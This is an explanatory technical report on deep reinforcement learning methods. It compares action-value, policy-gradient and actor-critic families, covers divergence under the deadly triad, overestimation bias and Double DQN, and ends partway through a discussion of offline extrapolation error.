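# Action-value, policy-gradient and actor-critic methods in deep reinforcement learning, and how each fails

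## The learning problem and the three families

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward, without being given correct answers. The agent acts, its surroundings (the environment) return a new situation and a number (the reward), and a learning rule adjusts the agent so that high rewards become more common. In deep reinforcement learning, the learning rule adjusts a neural network. Plaat (2026) recounts the best-known success in *Learning to Play*. AlphaGo, a DeepMind program that combined deep reinforcement learning with tree search, beat the Go professional Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. Developers now also use reinforcement learning to fine-tune language models.

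Most deep reinforcement learning methods belong to one of three families, which all work on the same problem. Action-value methods learn how good each action is and then take the good ones. Policy-gradient methods adjust the probabilities of actions directly. Actor-critic methods train a policy together with a value estimate that guides it. Model-based methods, which learn to predict the environment and plan with the predictions, are a separate branch.

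### States, rewards and returns

The usual formal model is the Markov decision process. At step t the agent is in a state sₜ, takes an action aₜ, receives a reward rₜ and arrives in a new state sₜ₊₁. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. The agent does not know these probabilities and sees only sampled states and rewards. Real tasks often break the Markov assumption. For example, a single video frame does not show which way a ball is moving, so designers commonly stack the last few frames and treat the stack as the state.

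The policy is the rule by which the agent acts:

π(a | s) = the probability of action a in state s

The return is the sum of rewards from step t on, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + … = rₜ + γGₜ₊₁

Discounting keeps the sum finite in a task that never ends (provided γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded), and it favours getting things done sooner. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17 (Murphy, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning*). With γ = 0, the agent maximises only the next reward. The designer chooses γ, much as they choose the reward, and a different γ can make a different behaviour optimal.

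Three more quantities describe how well things are going under a given policy π. The state value is the expected return from a state:

V(s) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s]

The action value is the expected return after taking a particular action first and following π from then on:

Q(s, a) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s, aₜ = a]

And the advantage is how much better that action is than the policy's average:

Adv(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

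Because V(s) is the average of Q(s, a) over actions drawn from the policy, the advantages in any state average to zero under that policy.

### A two-step example

A toy task with two states illustrates these definitions. In state A the agent can choose "stop", which gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, or "go", which gives a reward of 0 and leads to state B. In state B it can choose "left", which gives a reward of 0, or "right", which gives a reward of 3, and both end the episode. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

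Under the best policy the agent always goes right in B, so B has a value of 3. Then Q(A, go) = 0 + 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 and Q(A, stop) = 1, so the agent should go in A.

Now take a policy that chooses "right" only 20% of the time. State B is worth 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.6, and Q(A, go) drops to 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. "Stop" still gives a reward of 1, so the ranking of the two actions in A has flipped even though the environment is the same. An action value always depends on the policy followed afterwards. Here the two actions are equally good when the policy chooses "right" 37% of the time (1 divided by 2.7). An agent that chooses "right" less often than that does better by stopping in A, but then it gets no practice in B.

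The advantages in B under the clumsy policy are 3 − 0.6 = +2.4 for "right" and 0 − 0.6 = −0.6 for "left". Weighted by 20% and 80%, they sum to zero.

The best action values obey a recursive rule, the Bellman optimality equation, in which s′ is the next state and a′ ranges over the actions available there:

Q*(s, a) = E[r + γ · max over a′ of Q*(s′, a′)]

The calculation of 2.7 above was one application of it.

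### Exploration, data and training targets

An agent that always takes the action with the highest estimated value can fail to discover a better one. Suppose every estimate in the toy task starts at 0 and ties go to the first-named action, "stop". The agent stops, earns 1, rates "stop" above "go" from then on, and never sees B.

The simplest remedy is ε-greedy exploration. The agent takes a random action with probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimate. With ε = 0.1 and two actions, it takes the lower-rated action 5% of the time. Our agent would then choose to go in once every 20 episodes on average. Until it has seen the 3, it would go right in only one out of 20 of those, so it would discover the 3 about once every 400 episodes, in a task with just two decisions. Designers often start with a large ε and shrink it as training proceeds.

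ε-greedy takes no account of how far apart the estimates are. Boltzmann exploration does, by making each action's probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/τ), where the temperature τ sets the amount of randomness. Murphy's comparison, with ε = 0.1 and τ = 1, shows the difference. For two actions with estimates 4.9 and 5.1, ε-greedy gives 5% and 95%, Boltzmann 45% and 55%. For estimates of 1 and 9, ε-greedy still gives 5% and 95%, while Boltzmann practically never picks the worse action. The ε-greedy probabilities also jump: if the first pair of estimates becomes 5.05 and 4.95, the action that had 5% now has 95%.

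When an agent explores by acting partly at random, an on-policy method learns the value of the policy that produced the data, random actions included, while an off-policy method learns the value of a different policy, usually the greedy one. Suppose the agent that goes right in B 20% of the time already has accurate estimates for B. Sarsa, an on-policy action-value method, trains Q(A, go) towards 0.9 times the value of whichever action the agent takes in B. Those targets average 0.54, which is the correct value for the agent's own policy. Q-learning, an off-policy one, trains Q(A, go) towards 0.9 times the highest action value in B. That target is 2.7 whatever the agent does in B, which is the correct value for the greedy policy.

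In practice, on-policy and off-policy methods differ in what data they can use. As Murphy notes, Q-learning can train on transitions from older versions of the policy, or on logs from a system that never used reinforcement learning. A purely on-policy method needs fresh data after each change to the policy. Action-value and actor-critic methods both come in on-policy and off-policy versions, so this distinction is separate from the division into three families.

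Methods also differ in their training targets. The Monte Carlo approach plays the episode to its end and uses the full sampled return as the target. In the toy task, under the clumsy policy, the return after "go" is 2.7 a fifth of the time and 0 otherwise. The average is the correct 0.54, but the standard deviation is 1.08, twice the average, and even the mean of 100 episodes is typically off by about 0.11. Long episodes with many random events tend to make this worse. The agent also learns nothing until the episode ends.

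Bootstrapping replaces the rest of the episode with the learner's own estimate:

target = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁)

If the estimate for B is the correct 0.6, the target for "go" is 0.54 on every visit. If the estimate for B is still 0, the target is 0 on every visit, and more experience in A won't correct it until the estimate for B changes. Full returns are therefore noisy but right on average, while bootstrapped targets are steadier but contain any error in the estimates. Many methods combine the two, using several real rewards followed by an estimate.

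### What each family learns

In *Lecture 4b* of a university course on reinforcement learning, Poupart (2025) separates the families by whether they explicitly represent a policy, a value function or both. Q-learning has no explicit policy, policy gradient has no explicit value function, and actor-critic has both.

| Family | What the network outputs | What trains it | How the agent picks an action |
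|---|---|---|---|
| Action-value | One estimated value per action | The gap between an estimate and its target, usually a bootstrapped one | Highest value, with some exploration such as ε-greedy |
| Policy-gradient | A probability for each action (or, for continuous actions, the parameters of a distribution) | Sampled returns: actions that preceded high returns become more likely | A random draw from the policy |
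| Actor-critic | A policy from the actor and a value estimate from the critic | For the critic, returns or bootstrapped targets; for the actor, the critic's estimates | Usually a random draw from the actor; some versions output a single action |

The three kinds of learner update differently from the same episode. Suppose the agent chooses "go" in A and then "right" in B, collecting rewards of 0 and 3. A Q-learning agent that updates after each step, with all estimates starting at 0, first moves Q(A, go) towards 0.9 × 0, which leaves it at 0, and then moves Q(B, right) towards 3. Q(A, go) rises only when the agent chooses "go" on a later visit to A. A policy-gradient learner waits until the episode ends and then makes both actions more likely, weighting each by the return that followed it (2.7 from A, 3 from B). An actor-critic learner whose critic values B at 0.6 subtracts that from the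 3 and makes "right" more likely, with a weight of 2.4. If the agent had chosen "left" in B, the return would have been 0, so the plain policy-gradient update for that choice would also have been 0, but the actor-critic update would have had a weight of −0.6 and made "left" less likely.

Action values already imply a policy, but training one directly is useful mostly because finding the action with the highest value can be hard. An agent with a handful of joystick moves can compare their values, but for a robot arm whose motors accept any torque in a range, finding the best action is an optimization problem that must be solved at every step. A policy network avoids this problem. Murphy adds that policy-gradient methods provably converge to a local optimum for many common kinds of policy, whereas Q-learning may diverge once an approximation such as a neural network replaces the table of values.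 The drawback he gives is that the gradient estimate has very high variance, which can make learning slow. Actor-critic methods are largely an attempt to reduce that variance with a learned value function.

### Disputed borders

The three families overlap, and PPO (proximal policy optimization), a popular method that discourages large changes to the policy in any one round of updates, is the standard example of a method that is hard to classify. Murphy's overview table classifies PPO as "policy-based" but also lists an advantage function among the things it learns. His introduction uses "actor critic" for policy-gradient methods with a learned value or advantage function, which would include PPO. Many practitioners also call PPO actor-critic. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, avoids the question by covering REINFORCE (the basic policy-gradient algorithm), actor-critic learning and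 PPO in a single part of the book.

Actor-critic methods also overlap with action-value methods. In deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), the actor outputs one continuous action, and training moves that action towards the one with the highest learned Q-value. Although the name suggests a policy-gradient method, Murphy suggests thinking of this kind of method as a version of the deep Q-network, the best-known deep action-value method, for continuous actions.

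Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, whose textbook is the field's standard reference, define actor-critic methods more strictly. In a passage from the 2018 edition that the lecture slides *From Policy Gradient to Actor-Critic methods* reproduce, they exclude REINFORCE with a learned baseline (a value estimate subtracted from the return to reduce noise). That estimate is never used for bootstrapping, that is, as a training target for other estimates, and "only through bootstrapping do we introduce bias" and a lasting dependence on how good the approximation is. Another set of slides, *Being Actor-Critic*, summarizes this as a rule that a method with a policy and a critic is actor-critic only if the critic learns by bootstrapping.

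Their distinction is useful because it separates methods that fail in different ways, but it is awkward to apply to modern code. Typical PPO implementations have a setting, λ, that interpolates between bootstrapped and full returns. On complete episodes, λ = 1 removes the bootstrapping, so under the strict rule, changing λ alone could move PPO from one family to another.

From here on, this report therefore uses the broad convention and calls a method actor-critic if a learned value function shapes the actor's update. This includes PPO with its usual value network, DDPG, and REINFORCE with a learned baseline, although Sutton and Barto don't count the last as actor-critic. REINFORCE with no baseline, or with a plain average of recent returns as its baseline, is policy-gradient, and so is a variant of PPO without the value network. The drawback of this convention is that it puts a harmless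 baseline and a bootstrapping critic under one label, so readers can't tell from the label alone whether a method has the bias that worried Sutton and Barto.

Some of the untidiness is historical. Actor-critic designs are the oldest of the three, with early systems by Ian Witten in 1977 and by Barto, Sutton and Charles Anderson in 1983. Chris Watkins introduced Q-learning in 1989 and published a convergence proof with Peter Dayan in 1992, the same year Ronald Williams published REINFORCE. Neural networks became common much later. As Plaat remembers it, games researchers widely thought them too slow and inaccurate to be useful until 2013, when a simple network learned to play Atari games from pixels. Murphy credits a 2010 system as the first deep agent trained from pixels, though it compressed the images with one network before learning values with another. DeepMind's 2015 version, the deep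 Q-network, played at a level comparable to a professional games tester across 49 Atari games. Deep actor-critic methods followed quickly, with DDPG in 2015, the asynchronous method A3C in 2016, PPO in 2017 and soft actor-critic in 2018.

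## Learning action values from the learner's own estimates

Q-learning and Sarsa both store an estimate Q(s, a) for every action in every state. After each step they move one estimate part of the way towards a bootstrapped target, and the learning rate α sets how far:

Q-learning: Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Sarsa: Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ · Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

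The rules differ only in the target. In Sarsa's target, a′ is the action the agent actually takes next. The bracketed term in either rule is the temporal-difference (TD) error, the difference between the target and the current estimate.

Suppose a Q-learning agent in the two-step task starts with all values at 0, has a learning rate of 0.5, and keeps choosing "go" and then "right".

| After episode | Q(A, go) | Q(B, right) |
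|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.675 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 1.35 | 2.625 |
| 4 | 1.856 | 2.813 |

The reward affects Q(A, go) one episode late, through the estimate for B (0.5 × 0.9 × 1.5 = 0.675). In a chain of 500 decisions with a single reward at the end, the estimate for the first state would stay at 0 for 499 episodes.

Sarsa would produce the same table, since "right" is both the best action and the one taken. The two methods give different results if the agent goes left in the fourth episode. Q-learning still uses the 2.625 for "right", so Q(A, go) rises to 1.856 as before. Sarsa uses the 0 for "left", so Q(A, go) falls from 1.35 to 0.675. Both updates would be the same if a human operator forced the agent to go left.

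### Inside a deep Q-network

A table with one cell per state and action is impractical for Atari screens, so the deep Q-network (DQN) replaces it with a neural network with parameters θ. Training repeats five steps. The numbers below are settings used for the DQN variants in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018).

1. The agent picks an action ε-greedily and saves the transition (s, a, r, s′) in a replay buffer, which holds a million of them.
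2. The learner draws 32 stored transitions at random.
3. For each one it computes a target, y = r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′; θ⁻). Here θ⁻ stands for the parameters of the target network, an older copy of the main network. If the episode ended, y is just r.
4. It takes a gradient step on the squared error (y − Q(s, a; θ))², treating y as a constant.
5. Every 2,500 agent steps it copies θ into θ⁻.

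The learner samples from a replay buffer because successive video frames are nearly identical. Without the buffer, according to *The Role of Target Update Frequencies in Q-Learning* (2026), the network tends to overfit to the current states and actions and hardly generalizes. Random sampling mixes old and new situations and lets the learner use each transition more than once. It also trains the network on the behaviour of older policies, which makes the learning more off-policy.

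When one network supplies both the prediction and the target, each update shifts both, which *Target-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes can lead to divergence. The target network guards against this feedback loop by staying frozen between copies, which makes the task ordinary regression until the next copy. But freezing also delays learning. Leaving generalization aside, each copy lets a reward affect value estimates only one transition further back, so a 500-step chain needs about 500 copies, or 1.25 million agent steps at the setting above.

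The prediction that minimizes squared error is the average of the noisy targets, which suits action values because an action value is an average return. But the gradient of a squared error grows with the size of the error, and rewards are single points in some Atari games and thousands in others. DQN therefore clips every reward to the range from −1 to 1, which keeps the gradients on a similar scale and allows the same learning rate to be used for many games. Clipping also makes the agent treat a 10-point reward and a 1,000-point reward as equal.

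The update in step 4 treats y as fixed, even though y also depends on the learner's estimates. The procedure therefore isn't gradient descent on any objective, and repeated updates aren't guaranteed to converge.

### The deadly triad

Value estimates can grow without limit when a learner combines function approximation (a network or formula shared between states, instead of a table), bootstrapping, and off-policy data. Sutton and Barto called this combination the "deadly triad", and DQN uses all three.

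The standard small example has two states and one parameter, w. The first state leads to the second, and the second leads back to itself. All rewards are 0, so both true values are 0. The estimated values are w for the first state and 2w for the second, so setting w = 0 makes both exactly right.

Now update only the first state, starting from w = 1 with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.99. The estimate is 1 and the target is 0.99 × 2 = 1.98, so w rises to 1.098. But the second state shares the parameter, so its value has risen too, to 2.196, and the next target is 2.17. The gap between estimate and target is now wider than before the update. In general,

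w ← w + α(2γw − w) = w · [1 + α(2γ − 1)] = 1.098w

After 100 updates, w is above 11,000.

Updates to the second state shrink w, but only slightly. The estimate there is 2w and the target is 1.98w, so each update multiplies w by 0.996, and it takes 24 of them to cancel one update of the first state. An on-policy learner makes enough of these updates because the agent spends almost all its time in the second state. Off-policy data may not include that state often enough. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) works through the same example with 1% of the data on the second state, and w grows almost as fast as with none.

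Removing either of the other ingredients also makes the example converge. If a table stores a separate value for each state, updating the first state's value doesn't change the second's, and the first settles at 0.99 times the second. If the targets are full returns, the target is always 0, so w shrinks by 10% per update.

Van Hasselt and colleagues point out that a target network doesn't stop this growth. While the target network's weight is frozen at w⁻, the main network's weight settles at 1.98w⁻. The learner then copies that value to the target network, and the next round nearly doubles it again. The weight still grows without limit, but far more slowly, doubling about once per copy instead of once every seven or eight updates.

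*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that any two of the triad's three ingredients are safe together. Its example is TD-Gammon, a successful backgammon program that bootstrapped with a neural network but learned on-policy from its own games. With neural networks, however, this rule can fail. In *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning*, Gallici, Fellows and colleagues (2024) split the stability condition into two parts, one for off-policy sampling and one for the network's nonlinearity, and the nonlinear part can fail even on on-policy data. Nor does combining all three ingredients always cause divergence. *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L^2* (2025) builds on a 2024 proof that the weights of Q-learning with a linear approximator stay bounded if the agent explores with a particular softmax policy, although bounded weights can still be badly wrong.

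### Divergence in practice

According to Plaat, the theory discouraged most researchers from using nonlinear approximators for some time. DQN then learned to play Atari games with all three elements of the triad, and van Hasselt and colleagues investigated why it worked.

They trained 336 variants of DQN on 57 Atari games, three runs each, for about 20 million frames per run. The variants differed in how they computed the target, how many real rewards they summed before bootstrapping (1, 3 or 10), how large the network was, and how strongly they favoured transitions with large TD errors when drawing from the buffer. Since the rewards were clipped and γ was 0.99, no true value could exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 in magnitude. They called any estimate beyond ±100 "soft divergence".

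No run diverged to infinity, but soft divergence was common, and its frequency depended heavily on the target. Value estimates exceeded 100 in 61% of runs with plain Q-learning, which used no target network. They did so in 33% of runs with a variant that reduced the overestimation caused by taking a maximum but still took its values from the network in training. Variants that took their values from a target network were the most stable, and the one that also corrected for overestimation showed soft divergence in about 10% of runs at every network size.

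The number of real rewards mattered even more. With plain Q-learning, 94% of the one-step runs soft-diverged, against 21% of the 10-step runs. Favouring surprising transitions, which pulls the training data further from the agent's own experience, raised the rate from 52% to 77%. Only the prediction about network size failed. Plain Q-learning soft-diverged in 53% of runs with the smallest networks and 67% with larger ones, although the researchers had expected bigger networks to behave more like tables and diverge less.

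Most of the runaway estimates eventually shrank. Values often rose above a million early in training and then typically fell back below 100. With one more learnable parameter, the values in the two-state example also grow at first and then converge to 0. Runs with unrealistic values still tended to score lower, though some had estimates around 1,000 and decent scores, presumably because the inflation left the ranking of the actions roughly intact.

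The percentages need careful interpretation because they average over settings that nobody would choose and come from runs of 20 million frames, a tenth of a standard Atari training run. Surprisingly, the best-scoring configuration used the plain Q-learning target, the least stable of the four, with 10-step returns, a large network and uniform sampling. Less frequent bootstrapping seems to have made up for the lack of a target network.

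### Errors that build up along the way

A learner can avoid divergence and still get long tasks wrong. *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* (Xu, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) shows that in a deterministic chain of H steps, with a fixed policy, no discounting and a known value at the end, the error in a state's value is exactly the sum of the one-step errors from that state to the end of the chain.

Suppose each one-step error has size 0.01 and the chain has 1,000 steps. If the errors are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, they partly cancel, and the start state's value estimate is off by about 0.01 × √1000 = 0.32. If they all have the same sign, it is off by 10. The average squared TD error is 0.0001 in both cases, so a developer can't tell them apart from the training loss. Discounting limits the total error, so with γ = 0.99, same-sign errors add up to at most 1.

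Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, tested this on a "combination lock", a line of states in which one action moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. Each step gives a reward of -1 until the agent reaches the end. They trained a one-step DQN and a 64-step DQN on locks of 256 to 4,096 states. The two had similar TD errors, but the one-step version had much larger errors against the true values, and its performance fell faster as the lock got longer. The errors also grew with distance from the goal, as expected from the sum. Bigger networks, lower learning rates and slower target updates helped little or not at all.

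Their larger experiment tested whether more data would solve the problem. It used offline reinforcement learning, in which the learner trains on a fixed dataset without acting. For each of four hard simulated robot tasks, the team generated up to a billion transitions, about 1,000 times the usual amount. None of four standard methods solved all the tasks, and all four scored zero on the hardest one, which involves moving eight cubes. Scaling one method up to 591 million parameters did not fix this. Switching the same method to n-step targets, with the network and the training objective otherwise unchanged, substantially improved results on many of the tasks.

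That last comparison is good evidence that long chains of bootstrapping are a bottleneck, but they aren't the only one. One of the four failing methods was pure imitation, which doesn't bootstrap, and on the cube task only a policy split into subgoals and short-range actions scored above zero. Even the team's best method, which shortened both the bootstrapping chain and the policy's planning distance, didn't master all four tasks.

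### Longer targets and their price

An n-step target sums n real rewards before it bootstraps:

y = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₜ₊ₙ₋₁ + γⁿ · max over a′ of Q(sₜ₊ₙ, a′)

In the toy task, the two-step target after "go, right" is already 2.7 in the first episode, so Q(A, go) reaches 1.35 then instead of in the third. But if the stored episode is "go, left", the two-step target is 0, although "go" was the right choice. In *Long-Horizon Q-Learning*, Abraham, Shi and Finn (2026) describe the basic flaw of n-step targets on off-policy data as giving a good action a low target because of what an older policy did next. On the longest maze task in their benchmark, performance got worse as n grew.

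Xu and colleagues put the trade-off into one formula. For a chain of H steps, with L the average squared TD error and Ā the average advantage of the logged actions (negative if they were mistakes),

(error at the start)² ≈ (H/n) · L + (1 − 1/n)² · H² · Ā²

With H = 1,000 and L = 0.0001 as above, one-step targets give an error of 0.32. If L stays the same, 10-step targets reduce the error to 0.1 on perfect data, and to 0.13 if the logged actions lose 0.0001 each on average. If the actions lose 0.001 each on average, the error rises to 0.91, so even slightly suboptimal data can make the longer targets worse than one-step targets. Park's combination-lock experiment avoided this problem because the correct answer on its data was the same for both versions of DQN.

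Much of the work in 2026 therefore tries to use long stretches of experience selectively. Abraham and colleagues keep the one-step target and add one-sided penalties. A recorded sequence of actions gives a lower bound on what is achievable, so "go, right" pushes Q(A, go) up towards 2.7, while "go, left" changes nothing because it shows only that "go" is worth at least 0. A second penalty pushes later estimates down if they imply that acting well earlier would have been worse. This argument is exact only on average, so a single lucky sequence in a random environment can push a value too high.

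Xu and colleagues instead extend the target through a logged action only if the critic rates it at least as highly as the best of several alternatives sampled from a model of the logged behaviour. In the toy task, once the critic ranked the two actions correctly, the target would continue through "right" and stop at "left". Both teams report that their methods beat one-step and n-step learning on long robot tasks, and Xu's method also beat Abraham's. Most of its targets were only one or a few steps long, so its advantage came from choosing where to extend them. A critic that ranks actions wrongly would presumably lead it to extend them in the wrong places.

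Another popular approach is action chunking, in which the learner treats a short run of actions as a single decision, so there are fewer steps in the chain. *Offline RL with Hierarchical Action Chunking* (2026) argues that this shortens the horizon only by a constant factor. *Decoupled Q-Chunking* (2025) guarantees a near-optimal result only under a condition on how the data behaves when the agent commits to a whole chunk in advance. As a compromise, *Chunk-Guided Q-Learning* (2026) keeps a one-step critic and pulls it towards a chunk-based one. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that training on fixed-length segments can make good and bad policies indistinguishable, even in simple deterministic tasks with unlimited data. Shortening the horizon therefore can't be a general solution, even if it does well on benchmarks.

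### Changing the loss or the network

*Stop Regressing* (Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues, 2024) keeps the targets but replaces the squared error with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. The network predicts probabilities for a row of value bins, and its value estimate is the average of the bins weighted by those probabilities. With bins at 2 and 3, a target of 2.7 could become 30% on 2 and 70% on 3. The paper's preferred version, HL-Gauss, spreads the target over about six neighbouring bins in a bell shape.

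HL-Gauss brought large gains in several settings, including about 30% on Atari with one type of expandable network and 67% higher peak performance on simulated robot manipulation. Bigger networks often stopped helping or did harm with squared error, but they could improve results with HL-Gauss. Predicting bins while keeping the squared error brought no benefit, so the loss itself seems to matter.

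Atari benchmarks usually add randomness by sometimes repeating the agent's previous action. In a control experiment without this randomness, HL-Gauss and squared error performed about equally well, so much of the benefit of HL-Gauss on Atari seems to come from handling noisy targets. HL-Gauss also doesn't shorten the chain of bootstrapping. Park and colleagues used a cross-entropy loss for the values in their best method in 2025, but they still needed to shorten the horizon.

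Gallici and colleagues added layer normalization to the network, which rescales the activations inside a layer to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so no state can have much larger internal features than another. The two-state example diverges because the second state's feature is twice the first's. If the two had features of equal length, updating the first state would always shrink the gap between estimate and target. With many states some instability can remain, and a small penalty on the weights of the last layer removes it. The researchers prove that a wide enough network with both changes converges without a target network or replay buffer, even on off-policy data.

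Their algorithm, PQN, is close to the original Q-learning rule with normalization added. It collects fresh data from many copies of the environment at once instead of using a large buffer. PQN converged when tested on a classic example that Leemon Baird designed in 1995 to make such learners diverge. On Atari, it matched the median score of Rainbow, an elaborate descendant of DQN, in roughly a fiftieth of the training time, though with slightly more data. It reached human level in 40 of 57 games and did worst in games where exploration is hard. PQN also relies on multi-step targets, and it scored significantly worse without them on a subset of 10 games.

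The proof covers only stability. As Gallici and colleagues note, a learner can converge to values that are still wrong, so normalization doesn't fix errors that add up over a long task. It also depends on a simulator that takes little compute and can run in many copies, which a robotics team with a fixed dataset doesn't have. Target networks remain in common use, and Abraham's and Xu's 2026 methods both use one to compute their targets.

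## Choosing the highest estimated value

The target in Q-learning contains a maximum over estimated values, which tends to be too high even when each estimate is right on average. Suppose a state has ten actions, each with a true value of 0, and the estimates have independent errors that follow a standard normal distribution. The highest of the ten estimates is then 1.54 on average, although the true maximum is 0.

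Thrun and Schwartz analysed this bias in 1993. It grows in proportion to the errors and also with the number of actions, from 0.56 for two actions to 1.82 for 18, the size of the full Atari action set. *ADDQ* (2025) proves a lower bound on the bias in a small test problem, and the bound holds for any exploration rule that explores enough. The errors can come from any source. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) fitted curves to noise-free true values at a handful of states. The more flexible curve matched every sampled state exactly but had larger errors between them, so the maximum was overestimated by more.

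The bias nearly disappears when one action is clearly the best. In state B of the toy task, "right" is worth 3 and "left" is worth 0. With the same standard normal errors, the higher of the two estimates averages 3.01.

Bootstrapping passes inflated values on to earlier states, where another maximum can add to them. In the 1,000-step chain from the previous section, the policy was fixed, so independent errors of 0.01 partly cancelled and left the start value off by about 0.32. Suppose instead that every state in the chain has ten equally good actions, whose estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 0.01. Taking the maximum adds about 0.015 at every step, so the start value ends up about 15 too high. Discounting with γ = 0.99 would limit the excess to about 1.5.

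### Choosing with one estimate, scoring with another

Double Q-learning, which van Hasselt introduced in 2010, keeps two sets of action values, Q₁ and Q₂. After each step the learner picks one of them at random to update. If it picks Q₁, the rule is

Q₁(s, a) ← Q₁(s, a) + α[r + γ · Q₂(s′, a*) − Q₁(s, a)], where a* is the action with the highest Q₁(s′, a′)

In the ten-action state, a* is the action with the largest positive error in Q₁. If the errors in Q₂ are independent of those in Q₁, Q₂'s estimate of that action's value still averages 0, so the bias is gone.

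Double estimation tends to underestimate the highest value when the actions differ in value, because Q₁ sometimes picks a worse action and Q₂ then gives it, on average, its correct lower value. The table shows the average error for two actions whose estimates have standard normal errors.

| True gap between the actions | Maximum of one set of estimates | Double estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.56 | 0 |
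| 1 | +0.20 | −0.24 |
| 3 (state B) | +0.01 | −0.05 |

Double estimation therefore helps most where the actions are about equally good, and in state B it is slightly worse than the plain maximum. *Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning* (2026) mentions a variant that reduces this underestimation with an extra value estimator. The variant also removes "non-optimal fixed points", wrong values at which Double Q-learning can settle.

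### Double DQN on Atari

To avoid training a second network, van Hasselt and colleagues used the target network that DQN already has. Their Double DQN chooses the next action with the current network and scores it with the older copy:

y = r + γ · Q(s′, a*; θ⁻), where a* is the action with the highest Q(s′, a′; θ)

The researchers trained the algorithm on 49 Atari games, for 200 million frames per game, and compared the value estimates of DQN and Double DQN with the discounted returns the trained agents received. DQN's estimates were too high in all 49 games. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, they rose so steeply that the researchers plotted them on a logarithmic scale, and scores dropped as the estimates rose. Double DQN was much more stable in both games. The researchers concluded that the instability was caused by overestimation rather than by a general problem with off-policy learning. The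 later study of 336 DQN variants suggests that overestimation is only part of the explanation, since a similar correction made unrealistic values less common but didn't eliminate them.

Scores also improved. Each cell in the table gives the median score over the 49 games, with the mean in brackets. Random play scores 0% and a human tester scores 100%.

| Start of each test game | DQN | Double DQN | Double DQN, tuned |
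|---|---|---|---|
| The game's normal start, after a short random wait | 93.5% (241%) | 114.7% (330%) | not reported |
| A position from a human expert's game | 47.5% (122%) | 88.4% (273%) | 116.7% (475%) |

The untuned Double DQN used settings that other researchers had chosen for DQN, so any unfairness in the comparison favored DQN. From the normal start, Double DQN scored 617% in Road Runner against DQN's 233%, and 180% in Asterix against DQN's 70%. But DQN scored higher in 18 of the 49 games, including Centipede, where it scored 63% against Double DQN's 21%. The tuned version of Double DQN also explored less and had a slightly different output layer, so its extra gain isn't all due to better value estimates.

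Another tuning change was to copy the current network into the target network a third as often. Immediately after each copy, the two networks are identical, so Double DQN is the same as DQN. Later, the target network still shares many of the current network's errors. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) found in *Deep Double Q-learning* that Double DQN still overestimated in 56 of 57 games. The exception was Montezuma's Revenge, in which both DQN and Double DQN had scored zero in the 2015 tests.

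Their own algorithm trains two sets of action values on different batches and uses each set to evaluate the actions selected with the other. Compared with Double DQN, it reduced overestimation in 42 of the 57 games and performed better in 47. Its average score, excluding the top and bottom quarters of the results, was 31% higher. The two sets of values shared most of a network. When Nagarajan and colleagues gave each set its own network, the estimates were often too low, and the gain in score fell to 23%. On 11 games they also gave each network its own half of the data, which lowered the estimates further and made the scores substantially worse. Making the estimates more independent reduces the bias, but it also gives each network less to learn from, which beyond some point harms performance more than the lower bias helps.

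Many other corrections follow the same general idea. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) lists methods that average the estimates of several past networks, methods that take the lowest estimate from a group of networks, and the actor-critic method TD3, which uses the lower of two critics' estimates.

### When inflated values change behaviour

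Adding 5 to every action value would not change what the agent does, because the agent only compares the values. DQN learned to play Pong optimally despite slightly inflated estimates.

Overestimation can lead the agent to choose a worse action when it is larger for some actions than for others. Suppose "go" in the toy task instead leads to a state with ten actions, all worth 0, whose estimates have standard normal errors. The highest of the ten estimates averages 1.54, so Q(A, go) averages 0.9 × 1.54 = 1.39. This is more than the 1 for "stop", so the agent chooses "go" even though it earns nothing.

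If the agent keeps acting, it can correct this mistake by trying the overrated actions, receiving 0 and lowering its estimates. Overestimation can therefore lead to some useful exploration, but it is a poor substitute for deliberate optimism. Exploration bonuses raise the values of rarely tried actions, but, as van Hasselt and colleagues point out, the maximum inflates values after the learner has updated them, so the agent can be overoptimistic where it seems to have good evidence.

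### Learning from a fixed dataset

Offline learners can't correct their estimates by acting. Suppose every logged visit to state B takes "right", which is worth 3, and the network's estimate for the untested "left" is 5. The target for "go" becomes 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 instead of 2.7. An online agent would try "left", receive 0 and reduce the estimate. The offline learner has no transition showing that 5 is wrong, and it can fit its targets perfectly, so the error may not show up in the training loss.

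Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, named this problem extrapolation error. They demonstrated it with DDPG on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. In DDPG the actor takes the place of the maximum, since it learns to output the action the critic rates highest. In each of three experiments, a DDPG agent learned only from data that another DDPG agent had collected:

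- **Final buffer.** The data came from the whole training run of the other agent, a million steps with a lot of random noise in the actions. The offline agent's value estimates were still highly unstable, and it performed worse than the agent that had collected the data.
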